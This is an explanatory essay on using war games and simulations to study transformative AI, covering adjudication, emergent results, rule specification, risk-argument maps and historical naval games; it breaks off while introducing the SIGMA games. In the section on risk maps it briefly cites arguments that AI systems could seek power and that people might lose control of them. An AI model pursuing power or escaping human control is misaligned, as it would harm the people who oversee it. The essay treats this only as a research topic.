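# War Games and Simulations of Transformative AI

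## What war games are and how a result can emerge from one

A war game is an exercise in which people or machines make decisions in a simulated conflict or competition, and those decisions affect what happens next. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces the form to Prussia in the late eighteenth century. Armies used it to teach strategy where mistakes had no real consequences, and businesses, hospitals and governments adopted it later. In the past decade, a small group of researchers has applied it to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of their games feature artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ.

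Peter Perla, who wrote the field's standard textbook, defines a war game as a model of warfare in which events shape the players' decisions and those decisions shape events. *How Can the Coast Guard Use Gaming?* (Tingstad, Wong and Savitz, 2020) adopts his wording. NATO's handbook on the subject lists three ingredients: players who decide, friction from the mechanics of the game, and feedback. Feedback is the important part, because without it the exercise is just a discussion. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a "decision game" of an hour or two, in which players read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why, usually without affecting how the story continues. This is an easy way to collect opinions, but it hardly counts as a war game by Perla's definition.

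### Scenarios, forecasts and models

A scenario is the written situation from which a game starts, plus any later developments the designer prepared in advance. Planners also use scenarios without players, as Shell's did before the 1973 oil crisis. The reader of a scenario can't change it, and it contains only what its writer thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, a second player can supply some of those things.

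A forecast puts a probability on an outcome. Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate entrant in a tournament described in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, uses historical data to get a base rate (how often this sort of thing has happened before), then builds quantitative models from there. Playing a war game once doesn't produce a probability. If the game ends in war, these players found a path to war, but we still don't know how likely that path is. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, hold that war games can show how and why an outcome came about but don't predict what will happen in a crisis.

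A game-theory model is mathematics, despite the name. The analyst writes down the players, their options and what each player gains from every combination of choices, then works out what perfectly calculating players would do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both betrayed. This takes a minute to solve, but instructors still have students play it so that the students can observe what shapes their own choices, according to Bartels, a game designer at the American research organisation RAND. Playing a game can also help check a model. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, describes a RAND team that had drafted a game-theory model of conflict in space. Before paying to program thousands of cases, the team had experts play a short manual game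 to see whether the model matched how people behave.

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors each follow rules written beforehand by the modeller, who then observes the overall pattern. A human player can bluff, misread the situation or propose something the designer never listed, and Tingstad and colleagues distinguish gaming from computer simulation by the human at the centre of the problem. Language-model players have since made that distinction less clear. A language-model player is a large language model that is given a role in a game and chooses its moves. Nobody wrote its decision rule line by line, yet a researcher can have it play hundreds of runs. A game with only language-model players falls outside Perla's definition, which requires human players, but within the broader one.

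### One turn, from briefing to debriefing

A small game might have two AI companies, A and B, and one government. Each turn stands for six months. Each company has ten research teams, which it splits between making its AI system more capable and testing it for dangerous behaviour.

Before anyone plays, the designer needs an ontology, an explicit list of what exists in the simulated world: actors, resources, technologies, their properties and relations, and the actions allowed. The designer also needs a causal model, the rules for how actions and conditions change other conditions. In many games, much of this exists only in the mind of the facilitator, who leads the game and often adjudicates it.

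The facilitator opens by briefing everyone on the scenario and gives each player a sheet with a role, goals and some private information. A learns from its sheet that its money will last a year, and B learns of a rumour that A is ahead.

The players then negotiate, openly or in private, and commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen. Company A puts seven teams on capability and three on testing. Company B, worried by the rumour, puts nine on capability and one on testing. The government demands test results from both companies.

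Adjudication means deciding what these actions lead to, using fixed rules, dice, a human referee or a model. Suppose the designer has written two rules. A company with at least eight teams on capability gains a level, and a company with fewer than two teams on testing rolls a die and has an accident if it rolls a one. B gains a level and rolls a four, so it has no accident. A stays at its current level. No rule covers a government demanding results from a company that has almost none to show, so the facilitator decides that B stalls and a newspaper finds out.

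The facilitator now announces the new state of the world, in which B leads, the press is suspicious, and A's investors are nervous. A starts the next turn from this position and has to choose whether to follow B or keep its testing. B's move created this choice, though the designer may have expected it.

A debriefing follows the last turn. In the AI role-plays that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden, and the players said what had surprised them and where they disagreed with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. Players also give their reasons during the debriefing, and a list of moves doesn't contain these.

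### Forms of adjudication and forms of game

Two games with the same scenario and players can end differently because of adjudication, the way outcomes are settled. The British defence ministry's *Defence wargaming handbook*, as excerpted on the gaming blog zotrpg (2017), distinguishes free, rigid, semi-rigid, and minimal or consensual adjudication.

In rigid adjudication, written rules and dice determine every result, so two referees given the same moves and dice rolls must reach the same answer. In free adjudication, a referee decides what happens. Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame* traces this form to the Prussian-style *Kriegsspiel* of the years after 1870, in which an umpire used precedent, experience and argument to decide which of two opposing courses of action would prevail. In semi-rigid adjudication, the referee may overrule the result given by the rules. In the consensual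 form, the players agree among themselves on what happened. The handbook warns that role-play pulls a game towards the free and consensual forms, which makes sense because there are no tables for determining the effect of a persuasive speech.

Free adjudication can handle any move, but the outcome then depends on what the referee believes. Avin and colleagues concede that in their unstructured games the resolution of actions depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". Rigid adjudication is repeatable but excludes every move the designer failed to foresee. Mouat (2025), in *Wargaming Types and Methods*, arranges war games along a spectrum that reflects this tension, from creativity and original thought to analytical precision.

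The main forms of game combine these elements differently. In a seminar game, experts argue about a situation, but unlike people in an ordinary meeting, they must commit to decisions and hear the consequences. A tabletop exercise is a short, discussion-based game in which a facilitator leads players as they respond in role to a scenario. Often one person can run and adjudicate the whole game. The terms are used loosely. Tingstad and colleagues distinguish tabletop exercises from war games, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues count them as a basic kind of war game and include their own Intelligence Rising, a game about a race between states and AI companies, among them.

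In a matrix game, a player names an action, its intended effect and the reasons it would work. The other players give reasons it would not, and the referee weighs the two sets of reasons, often with a die roll whose odds depend on them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe matrices that score an action by the resources behind it. A rule-bound game builds its causal model into a board, cards or software. These games take a long time to build, test and learn.

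Multi-day games can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan. They usually need a "white cell", a group whose only role is to adjudicate. They allow the most detailed picture of a complicated situation, but they are expensive. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of typical American government games at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. If a sponsor can afford only one run, that limits what anyone can learn from the game.

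### What the game is for

Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise work from 2020 in which Bartels sorted policy games by purpose. A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it might develop. An alternative conditions game tests how changing the circumstances affects players' decisions. An innovation game is meant to produce options that break with current practice. In an evaluation game, the organisers judge the players' actions against a standard they set beforehand.

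In the example of the two companies, system exploration would mean asking AI researchers to play A and B and noting which dangers they raise. In an alternative conditions game, half the groups would play with the rumour about A and half without it. Innovation would mean asking the government player to devise a way of checking test results that no regulator has tried. Evaluation might mean checking whether a ministry's draft emergency plan meets its own deadlines. Only the alternative conditions game has a built-in comparison. System exploration collects the players' beliefs, so if ten experts share a mistaken belief, the game will reproduce it convincingly.

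All four are meant to produce information for policy. Teaching games have a different aim, and much of what would ruin a research game is harmless or even useful in them. Bartels describes classroom "mini-games" that last ten or fifteen minutes and offer a single decision with a handful of options. The teacher designs the whole world of the game, which is fine because the teacher already knows the lesson. Larger role-playing games let students bring in their own knowledge, and Bartels sees a real danger that players may learn wrong lessons that the play deeply reinforces. She recommends a session afterwards to correct them.

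A game meant to produce evidence must allow results that contradict its designer's expectations. It also needs a record of moves and the reasons for them, and rules that stay the same from run to run unless someone changes them deliberately. Many professional games don't meet these requirements. According to the CSIS article, a typical report gives the scenario, the roles and a narrative of each turn, but too little about the method for anyone else to repeat the exercise.

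In practice, games for teaching and games for research overlap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising primarily a teaching game and still draw strategic lessons from it. That can be legitimate, but what players learn from a game is separate from what its result shows about the world, because a player can come away shaken and better informed even if the designer had fixed the ending.

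### Schelling's street

Emergent behaviour is a pattern that arises when several actors interact and that no scenario, rule or referee prescribed. The standard illustration is a very simple agent-based model from Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), and a small version of it fits on one line.

On a model street, eight households of two kinds, A and B, alternate. A household is content if at least one next-door neighbour is of its own kind. The first discontented household from the left leaves, the others close the gap, and it rejoins the row at the nearest spot where it would be content. The process then repeats, starting again from the left.

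- At the start: A B A B A B A B
- After one move: B A A B A B A B
- After two moves: A A B B A B A B
- After three moves: A A B B B A A B
- After four moves: A A B B B B A A

Now everybody is content and nobody moves again. The street has gone from perfect alternation to a solid block of four Bs with As on either side. No household wanted that, since each would have been just as content in the more mixed street A A B B A A B B, and the rule for moving contains nothing about blocks. Schelling also found, on longer lines and on boards with empty squares, that fairly mild individual preferences can produce much sharper separation than anybody wanted.

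The pattern still depends on the rules. If the households are content with any neighbours, nobody moves and the street stays alternating. The clustering comes from the preferences and the moves together, and one has to play the moves through to see it.

### Three origins of a result, and how to tell them apart

In the example of the two AI companies, the run might end with both doing almost no safety testing, and somebody might report that as a finding about AI races. There are three ways this result could have come about.

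The designer may have written the result into the scenario. If A's briefing sheet says that the board has already dissolved the testing teams, the players did not produce that result. The CSIS article gives a military example. If a crisis game starts with China's leadership committed to war, Chinese forces mobilised and American forces out of position, "China always wins."

A rule or a referee may have dictated the result. Under the rule in the example, a company needs eight of its ten teams on capability to advance, so any company that advances has at most two teams on testing. A finding that leading companies neglect testing would only restate that rule. Even without a written rule, if the referee is convinced that safety agreements never last and makes each one collapse within a turn, agreements will fail however many the players sign.

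The result could instead have come from the players' interaction. B cut its testing because it heard that A was ahead. A saw B advance and cut its own testing, which confirmed B's fears. Both might have kept three teams on testing if either had trusted the other to do so.

Designers can separate these causes by changing the suspected rule, playing again and seeing whether the result still occurs. Here they would replace the threshold of eight teams with a rule that each extra team speeds up progress a little, so that a company can advance while keeping its testers. If the companies still strip their testing, the threshold didn't cause the result. Designers can test the briefing sheets in the same way by rewriting them, as the CSIS article proposes when it recommends a series of starting scenarios instead of one. They can test the referee's influence by giving the recorded moves to a second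 referee who hasn't seen the first one's rulings.

If a result survives several such changes, there is decent reason to think it came from the interaction. A result that disappears is harder to interpret, because the original rule may have dictated it or may only have given the players a reason to act as they did. The clustering on Schelling's street, for example, disappears if the households' preference is changed, even though no rule prescribed it. To help distinguish the two cases, one can keep the original rule and ask the players of A and B to be as cautious as the rules permit. If agreements still collapse every time, the players' choices weren't causing the collapse.

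Chance can also change the result, because players and dice rolls vary between runs. A pattern that turns up in half of all runs will be absent from three replays in a row one time in eight, even if the rules stay the same. So the test needs several runs with the old rule and several with the new one. Bartels makes a related point about the American naval games between the world wars, which are credited with producing new tactics. The new ideas came from many runs over many years, with changes to set-up, roles and rules, and from staff who compared the runs afterwards.

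### Why use games for transformative AI at all

One reason to use war games for transformative AI is that it has never happened, so forecasters can't start from a base rate as they usually would. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) notes that political scientists already use war games to study rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe.

The actors also respond to one another. How much a company spends on safety depends on what it thinks its rivals are doing, and governments react to the companies and to other governments. Avin and colleagues borrow a list of conditions that make role-play suitable, including several decision-makers whose choices interact, options that nobody can list with confidence, complex organisations that may have to work together, large expected changes, and conflict. AI development fits all of these rather well, which makes a game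 reasonable to try but doesn't show that its results are true.

Finally, some of the capabilities in question do not exist yet. The designer of a naval game can look up the range of a missile, but the designer of an AI game has to guess what a future system can do, how quickly it arrives and how anyone would know that it was safe, and then turn those guesses into rules. When a result looks striking, these are the first rules to change to see whether the result depends on them.

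## Specifying the world of an AI war game: entities, actions and causal rules

In *Wargaming AGI Development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Blough (2022) proposed that people who argue about AGI should borrow the games that train military officers in strategy. He had been reading published debates in which AI researchers kept asking one another for a concrete situation to argue about, and he thought a game would be a good way to generate such situations.

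His template was a student game that Lacey ran at the US Marine Corps War College and described in *How Does the Next Great Power Conflict Play Out?* (2019). Six teams of about five students fought three wars at once. Russia, China and North Korea were on one side, with Taiwan and the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific on the other. Before the fighting began, each team had $200 billion to spend on a list of about 75 advantages, from an extra aircraft carrier to a risky investment in quantum computing. No team wanted the carrier. The Americans lost a huge part of their money on quantum computing and spent another large sum on "directed diplomacy", which was needed to bring Germany and two other NATO members into the fight in Poland.

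The students chose to buy the diplomacy, but someone else had set the causal rule that diplomacy brings German troops. The result is only as reliable as that rule. Lacey acknowledges this kind of limit and says he designed the games to make students think, "not for serious analytical work".

Blough wanted to expand the shopping list and the diplomacy and cut back the combat, since fighting the AGI wasn't the point. He then looked for military counterparts to the quantities that a game of AGI development would need. Organisations working on AI and their funding could replace states and their budgets, and researchers could replace armed forces. Regulation might work like terrain or weather, or like the legislature in games about buying weapons, which creates events that the players must deal with. Secrecy already had a counterpart in the rules for spying. He knew of no counterpart for alignment,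 meaning how well an actor's aims match the ones it is supposed to have, and complained that it was the hardest thing in the game too. He suggested asking people who had thought about the subject for a long time to name its six to eight most important dimensions.

A commenter doubted that an AI war game would be worth much, because it would be speculation throughout, whereas military games seemed far better grounded. The commenter thought that running many scenarios under different assumptions might help, but that designing them to produce anything useful looked incredibly hard. Blough basically agreed. A military game rests on an established model and has some predictive power if that model is good. Nobody has a good model of AGI development, so a game about it would have none at this stage. It would still give players plausible, concrete situations against which to compare the models they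 do have. Players would also all have seen the same events, which should make their arguments faster.

This is a fair reply, but if a researcher's model of AI progress conflicts with what happened in a game, the game may be wrong, because its rules are guesses too. The comparison only helps if someone can find the particular rule on which the two differ, which requires the rules to be written down.

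### What a referee needs to know

Another commenter asked why quantum computing had been so valuable in Lacey's game, given how few uses for it were known. Lacey's article doesn't explain this. Someone replied with a guess at the rules that may be entirely wrong but that a referee could apply: a side with quantum computing can send messages that are secure against any side without it, its spying on such a side is 25 per cent more likely to succeed, and its computing power rises by 25 per cent.

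"AGI is built" gives a referee much less information. If a player announces that her company has built it, the referee must decide whether the system can do the company's own research, how much faster that research then goes, how many copies the company can run on its computers, and whether the other players find out. A referee who pictures a very good office assistant will give the company a profitable year, while one who pictures a machine that can outthink every government may end the game immediately. Both have followed the scenario, so if two groups get different endings, nobody can tell whether the players or the referees caused the difference.

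Designers can replace an ambiguous phrase with a condition and its effects, for example: "From capability level 10, each research team counts double, and rivals learn of this one turn later." This rule may be a poor guess about the future, but two referees will apply it in the same way, and critics can identify the number they dispute.

Regulators have the same trouble. People use the phrase "meaningful uplift" for the help an AI system might give to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase describes a real worry, but that nobody can enforce it consistently without defining it with a number.

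*Wargame Pathologies* (CNA, 2019) gives military designers a checklist of the parts of a game. It came out of discussions between CNA, an American research organisation, and the Naval War College about how professional games fail. The list includes the scenario, the database, the models, and the rules and procedures, which together cover most of the simulated world. For an AI game, the database would hold the actors and the quantities that describe them, with units and starting values. The models would be the rules by which those quantities change. The procedures would fix what each player may do, what resources each action uses, the order in which the referee resolves moves, and what each player sees. Designers can easily overlook the order of resolution, but if inspectors visit a company in the same turn that it moves its servers abroad, that order decides whether they find anything.

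### The ODD protocol

Scientists who build agent-based models had to solve a similar problem. Early descriptions of these models were often so incomplete that nobody else could rebuild them. In 2006 a group of ecologists proposed a standard format called ODD, for "Overview, Design concepts, Details", and Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, published its second update. It has seven elements, which fit an AI game fairly well:

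1. Purpose and patterns: the question the game should answer, and the facts about the real world that it ought to reproduce.
2. Entities, state variables and scales: the companies and states, the numbers that describe each of them, and the length of a turn.
3. Process overview and scheduling: who does what, in which order, and when the numbers change.
4. Design concepts: eleven general matters, among them which behaviour the designer imposes by rule and which arises from the agents' own decisions.
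5. Initialization: the starting values.
6. Input data: figures from outside that drive the run, such as a forecast of chip supply.
7. Submodels: the exact rule for each process.

The format's guidance is stricter than the list suggests. A modeller who says only that a model's purpose is to "explore" a subject has not yet said what the model must contain or how to tell whether it has succeeded. Modellers also need to define their terms. Grimm and colleagues give the example of a model meant to predict a town's "vulnerability to flooding", which could mean drownings, traffic delays or damaged houses. They advise modellers to "describe what the program does, not what you think the model does", because modellers tend to describe the story in their heads.

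Lacey wrote his article as a lively account, not as documentation, and it shows how soon a reader gets stuck without a specification of the game's world. Lacey writes that Russia and China had to split their funding, which could mean that they shared a single $200 billion or that each had to divide its own $200 billion between purposes. Anyone rerunning the game would have to choose between these readings.

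Full descriptions typically take five to ten pages, and complicated models need more than thirty. An AI war game also fits the format badly in two places. Human players have no submodel to write down, and a human referee has no program, so the nearest equivalent is a record of the referee's rulings. The first element is also a poor fit. An ecologist can check whether simulated fish behave like real fish. When a model has no real system behind it, Grimm and colleagues let general beliefs about how the agents should behave serve as the patterns, and a game about transformative AI would have to rely heavily on such beliefs.

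### Maps of the argument about AI risk

A designer deciding which rules to write could start from what AI researchers already disagree about. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps those disagreements, expanding a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the field's "cruxes", the points on which larger disagreements depend. The project's members reviewed the literature, consulted experts and drew the map in software that can also hold probabilities. The map covers reasoning about AI by analogy, the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly capabilities might grow, whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own, what safety research could change, and how people might lose control.

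Researchers disagree, for example, about whether an advanced AI would act like an agent with goals. The answer affects whether such a system would try to improve itself or design a successor, and therefore how fast its capabilities could rise. Anyone who writes a rule for the speed of AI research takes a position on these questions, perhaps without noticing.

An arrow between two boxes on the map means that knowing about one should change the estimate for the other, so the map isn't quite a causal model. For example, analogies with human evolution inform estimates of how AI will progress, but no player can affect human evolution. The map also has no actors who can make moves. A designer can take questions from the map but still has to write the game's rules.

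Attaching probabilities turns such a map into a Bayesian network, in which each box has a table giving its probability for every combination of the boxes that point to it. These tables grow quickly, from eight rows when three yes-or-no boxes point to a box to 1,024 when ten do. In his master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tries to have language models do this work. In his system, AMTAIR, a language model first extracts the claims from a written argument and identifies which claims influence which. It then estimates how likely each claim is, given the others. One of his examples is a passage arguing that AGI would lead to rapid self-improvement, then to AI systems that seek power, and so to a threat to humanity's existence. The network gives this threat a probability of 0.65 if the systems seek power and 0.001 if they don't.

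Critics object that exact probabilities for unprecedented events create false confidence. Meyer answers that the alternative is a set of conflicting mental models that nobody has written down, and that failed extractions often expose ambiguities that human readers had overlooked. Both points seem right, and his own examples support them. In a textbook exercise about a wet lawn, the system converts the statement that people "usually don't run" the sprinkler when it rains into a probability of about 0.01 that it is running, though most people would also say "usually don't" if it ran on one rainy day in ten. Meyer also gives 5 per cent as the combined risk in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe, a discrepancy readers can catch only because he lists the six probabilities, which multiply to about 6.4 per cent.

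Most of the thesis's claims about the system's performance are expectations rather than test results. Meyer also concedes that the system struggles with implicit assumptions and complex conditionals. Arguments about AI are full of both, so people would have to check the system's output when much depends on it.

The bigger obstacle for a game designer is that a standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop. Jackson and colleagues point out that this makes it a poor fit for systems whose parts keep reacting to each other. An AI race is such a system, since Company A speeds up because Company B did, and B speeds up in response. Modellers can get round this by making a new copy of every variable for each turn, so that arrows run only from one turn to the next, but the network then grows with every turn. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, also found no agreement on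 which kind of model suits which AI risk. Results are hard to compare when two groups use different kinds of model for the same danger.

### Two companies and a state

The following world is invented and small enough to check by hand. Two companies, Alder and Birch, each have two numbers. Capability measures what their best AI system can do, and safety is the level of capability they know how to keep under control. Alder starts with 8 for both, Birch with 3 for both. The state has an alarm level, which starts at 0, and a number of inspections per turn, which starts at 1. Each turn, each company spends two points and the state chooses whom to inspect. All three commit at the same time, and the referee then applies four rules in order:

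1. Research: each point spent on capability or safety raises that number by 1.
2. Weights: no company can obtain the other's model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can use to run the system.
3. Accidents: a company whose capability exceeds its safety by 5 or more has an accident. The state's alarm rises by 1, and so does its number of inspections from the next turn on.
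4. Inspections: if an inspected company's capability exceeds its safety by 3 or more, it must spend its next two points on safety.

In turn 1, Alder splits its points and reaches 9 in both capability and safety. Birch is far behind and spends everything on capability, which takes it to 5 with a safety of 3. The state inspects Birch, finds a gap of 2 and lets it carry on. In turn 2, Alder notices Birch gaining on it and puts both points into capability. Birch does the same, which widens its gap to 4. Although neither Alder nor Birch has had an accident, the state inspects Birch again and orders it to spend its next points on safety.

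Now the designer changes only the rule about weights. A company may spend both its points on stealing the other's weights, which raises its capability to the level the other had at the start of the turn. Its safety doesn't change, because it doesn't get the people who know how to control the system. In turn 1 Alder plays as before, and Birch steals. Birch's capability rises to 8 while its safety is still 3, so it has an accident. The alarm goes up, and the inspectors, who had again picked Birch, order it to spend turn 2 on safety. Alder, with Birch now one level behind, again puts both its points into capability.

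| | Alder (capability / safety) | Birch (capability / safety) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 / 8 | 3 / 3 | 0 |
| No theft, after turn 1 | 9 / 9 | 5 / 3 | 0 |
| No theft, after turn 2 | 11 / 9 | 7 / 3 | 0 |
| Theft, after turn 1 | 9 / 9 | 8 / 3 | 1 |
| Theft, after turn 2 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 5 | 1 |

Without theft, the good ending did not depend on what the players did. Each company starts with no gap and can add at most four points of capability in two turns, so no company can reach a gap of 5. Birch can reach a capability of at most 7, which is below Alder's starting level.

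Theft makes it possible for Birch to have an accident or to overtake Alder. If the state inspects Alder in turn 1 while Birch steals, Birch can reach 10 in turn 2. That puts it ahead if Alder has spent at least three of its four points on safety.

Adding theft also changes the game in a less obvious way. Suppose Birch spends turn 1 on safety, raising it to 5, and steals Alder's system in turn 2. Birch has an accident if Alder put both its turn-1 points into capability, because the stolen system is then level 10, but not if Alder put even one of them into safety. Without theft, Alder couldn't change Birch's numbers, and the companies affected each other only through what their players feared. With theft, Alder's research can cause an accident at Birch. This effect isn't written in any rule, but follows from the rules on theft and accidents together.

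These rules define what can happen, but it takes players to find out whether someone playing Birch would really steal in turn 1, when an accident is certain.

### Tight and loose ontologies

Suppose that Alder's player, having read the new rule, offers in turn 1 to give Birch its safety methods. The offer is sensible, but no rule covers it. A strict referee would refuse it, while a permissive one would have to decide what effect the methods have. If they work at once, Birch's safety rises to 8 and its theft does no harm. If Birch's staff need a year to learn them, Birch has the accident anyway.

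Refusing to go beyond a fixed list of entities and actions makes it easier to compare runs. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), a study from the think tank CSIS, played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times and could compare a base scenario with more pessimistic and more optimistic ones, and with one in which Taiwan fought alone. A designer who improvises the rules can't make such comparisons, because two runs may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

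But the list in an AI game is itself a theory about the future, and the game's results don't show what the list leaves out. Twenty strict runs of the Alder game would never show a company sharing its safety methods, and a careless reader might conclude that companies don't share them. Blough wrote later in the thread that "we don't even have a good grasp of the space of variables". If so, a designer of an AI game who fixes the list early will probably get it wrong.

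A loose ontology can include things that a strict one leaves out, but it leaves the causal model to the referee's judgment, as Avin and colleagues found in their unstructured games. Nobody can then change one rule and play again, because nobody knows exactly what the rule was. Existing work varies in how much it specifies. Intelligence Rising fixes its technologies in a tree and leaves much else to the facilitator, while the mathematical models of an AI race put everything into equations.

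A designer can get some of both by playing loosely at first and writing down every ruling the referee improvises. Blough suggested something similar when he described plausible interactions in a game as a way of detecting which variables matter. Rulings that come up repeatedly become rules, which the designer then keeps fixed for a series of comparable runs. When the rules change again, a short list of the changes is enough, and Grimm and colleagues give guidance on describing a modified model this way. Even while the rules are fixed, the referee should record the moves players proposed that the rules didn't allow, because these are the best evidence of what the designer left out.

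## War games that real wars later tested

Nobody can yet check a game about transformative AI against the event it depicts. Military gamers sometimes can, because the war they played breaks out a few months or years later. People who argue that war games work cite the same few cases. Most retellings of these cases don't separate the question of whether the game resembled the war from the question of whether anyone in charge acted on it.

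### Newport, 1919 to 1941

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, taught officers largely by having them fight imaginary campaigns. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the Navy's plan for a war with Japan. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that gaming at the college contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to turning a navy of battleships into one built around aircraft carriers.

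The best-known witness is Admiral Chester Nimitz, a graduate of the college who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war. In 1960 he told students there that officers had played the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in it came as a surprise. An essay for the Hoover Institution quotes the remark and calls it part of a myth about the games. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History* (2019) takes another version from Friedman's book, in which Nimitz said the only surprise was the kamikaze attacks at the end of the war.

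The claim is weaker than it sounds, because in that second version "someone or other" at the college had experienced each event "at one time or another". Two decades of games will include much of what later happens and a great deal that never does, and an officer in 1935 could not have told which was which. Judging the games as forecasts would require counting the misses too. Nobody can count them all because some of the games no longer exist, as Friedman said in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a webinar on the college's archive.

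Some results also came from inaccurate figures. William Sims, who ran the college after the First World War, used its gaming data to argue that the Washington naval treaty, which limited the size of the major fleets, was a bad deal for the United States. According to Friedman, Sims had greatly overestimated the power of British guns. With the correct figures, the American fleet did rather better.

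The Big Game of 1933 changed American strategy through a detail that the players could easily have missed. The American fleet steamed straight for Manila, as the war plan required, and beat the Japanese because it had more ships. The college's evaluator, a Navy captain who wrote up the lessons of each game, then looked at the damage. Most of the American battleships had holes below the waterline and would float only as long as their pumps ran. The southern Philippines had no floating dry docks or repair yards, while the Japanese could go home to repair their ships. The winning fleet would therefore sink at anchor without having saved Manila, which fell before it could arrive.

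The evaluator's account reached the Chief of Naval Operations, who replaced the dash to Manila with a step-by-step advance across the Pacific. Friedman, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, says the Navy carried out this plan very successfully from 1943 to 1945. The Americans had won under the game's scoring, so a report that gave only the winner would have supported the old plan. The useful finding came from someone who read the record afterwards and examined the American losses.

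The war tested only part of this. Japan overran the Philippines in 1941 and 1942, and no fleet arrived to relieve them. But the Navy never attempted the dash to Manila, so nobody knows whether its damaged battleships would have sunk in their anchorages. The success of the new plan doesn't settle that question.

In other years the games had a less dramatic influence. According to Friedman, when the Navy asked the college how carriers should operate, the college based its answer on how often players had used them in different ways, and that answer affected the next class of ships. After 1933, the college lost its place in the office of the Chief of Naval Operations and became a school again. Friedman has not been able to find out exactly why. The Navy's war planners still received reports of the games, and only officers who had taken part in them could join the planning staff.

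Other historians put more weight on the players than on the reports. Logel, a professor in the college's war gaming department, writes for the Hoover Institution that the games succeeded by preparing officers to decide under uncertainty, not by predicting events. He describes John Lillard's *Playing War* (2014) as a history of how the games helped educate officers. Friedman's own example is Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who, like other officers who didn't fly, learned from the games what aircraft could do.

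Friedman contrasts this with the Royal Naval College of the 1930s, where students heard a single lecture on naval aviation and played one game, at the end of the course. He says the Royal Navy's record with aircraft was not generally outstanding. The contrast suggests that gaming mattered, but the two navies differed in so many other ways that it may have had little to do with their records.

### The rehearsal for Midway

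On 1 May 1942, the senior commanders of the Japanese fleet met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse an attack on Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific. Admiral Ugaki Matome, the fleet's chief of staff, ran the game as chief umpire. The player commanding the American forces sent bombers from the island against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki thought this ludicrous and reduced the hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* still counted as sunk, but it was returned to play in a game about the next campaign.

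A month later, American aircraft sank both ships at Midway, along with two other carriers. Retellings have embellished the story. *Battle of Midway*, published by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a version in which the player on the American side did exactly what Nimitz later did, with very similar results, and the umpire ruled his actions "impossible".

Rob Doane, curator of the museum at Newport, gives two reasons for caution in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). One is that the attack in the game came from bombers based on the island. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway found the Japanese carriers and dropped dozens of bombs, but none hit. Bombing from high altitude, they had almost no chance of hitting ships that were turning at high speed. Dive bombers sank the carriers. So Ugaki's ruling, though it looks arrogant, was more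 realistic about this kind of attack than the dice result.

Doane's other reason is that the story has a single source. No records of the game survive, and the account comes from Fuchida Mitsuo, an officer in *Akagi*'s air group, who described the game in a 1951 book that criticised the Japanese high command, including Ugaki. Fuchida got other things wrong. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records place them in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*.

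The rehearsal could still have been a poor war game even if this particular ruling was sound. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who wrote *Shattered Sword*, a history of the battle, call it "four days of scripted silliness". Friedman contrasts Newport's two-sided games with the Japanese practice, which he understands as carrying out the operation on paper and then asking whether anything could go wrong.

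The hobby blog Naval Wargames (2011) disputes even the usual complaint that the Japanese learned nothing from their games. It says the games led to an order for Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships in case American carriers appeared. If that is right, the Japanese had considered the danger that later destroyed their carriers.

The dice roll sank two ships that also sank in the real battle, but from a different cause. The game's causal rule for high-altitude bombing was wrong, and the roll matched the outcome by luck. A planner who trusted the result would have feared the bombers on the island, which turned out to be a minor threat.

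### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

The SIGMA games have a much better claim to having foreseen a war. The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency played SIGMA I-64 from 6 to 9 April 1964 to see what would happen if the United States tried to save South Vietnam by bombing the North. The archive entry for the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) lists three teams of about fifteen players, two moves and free adjudication.

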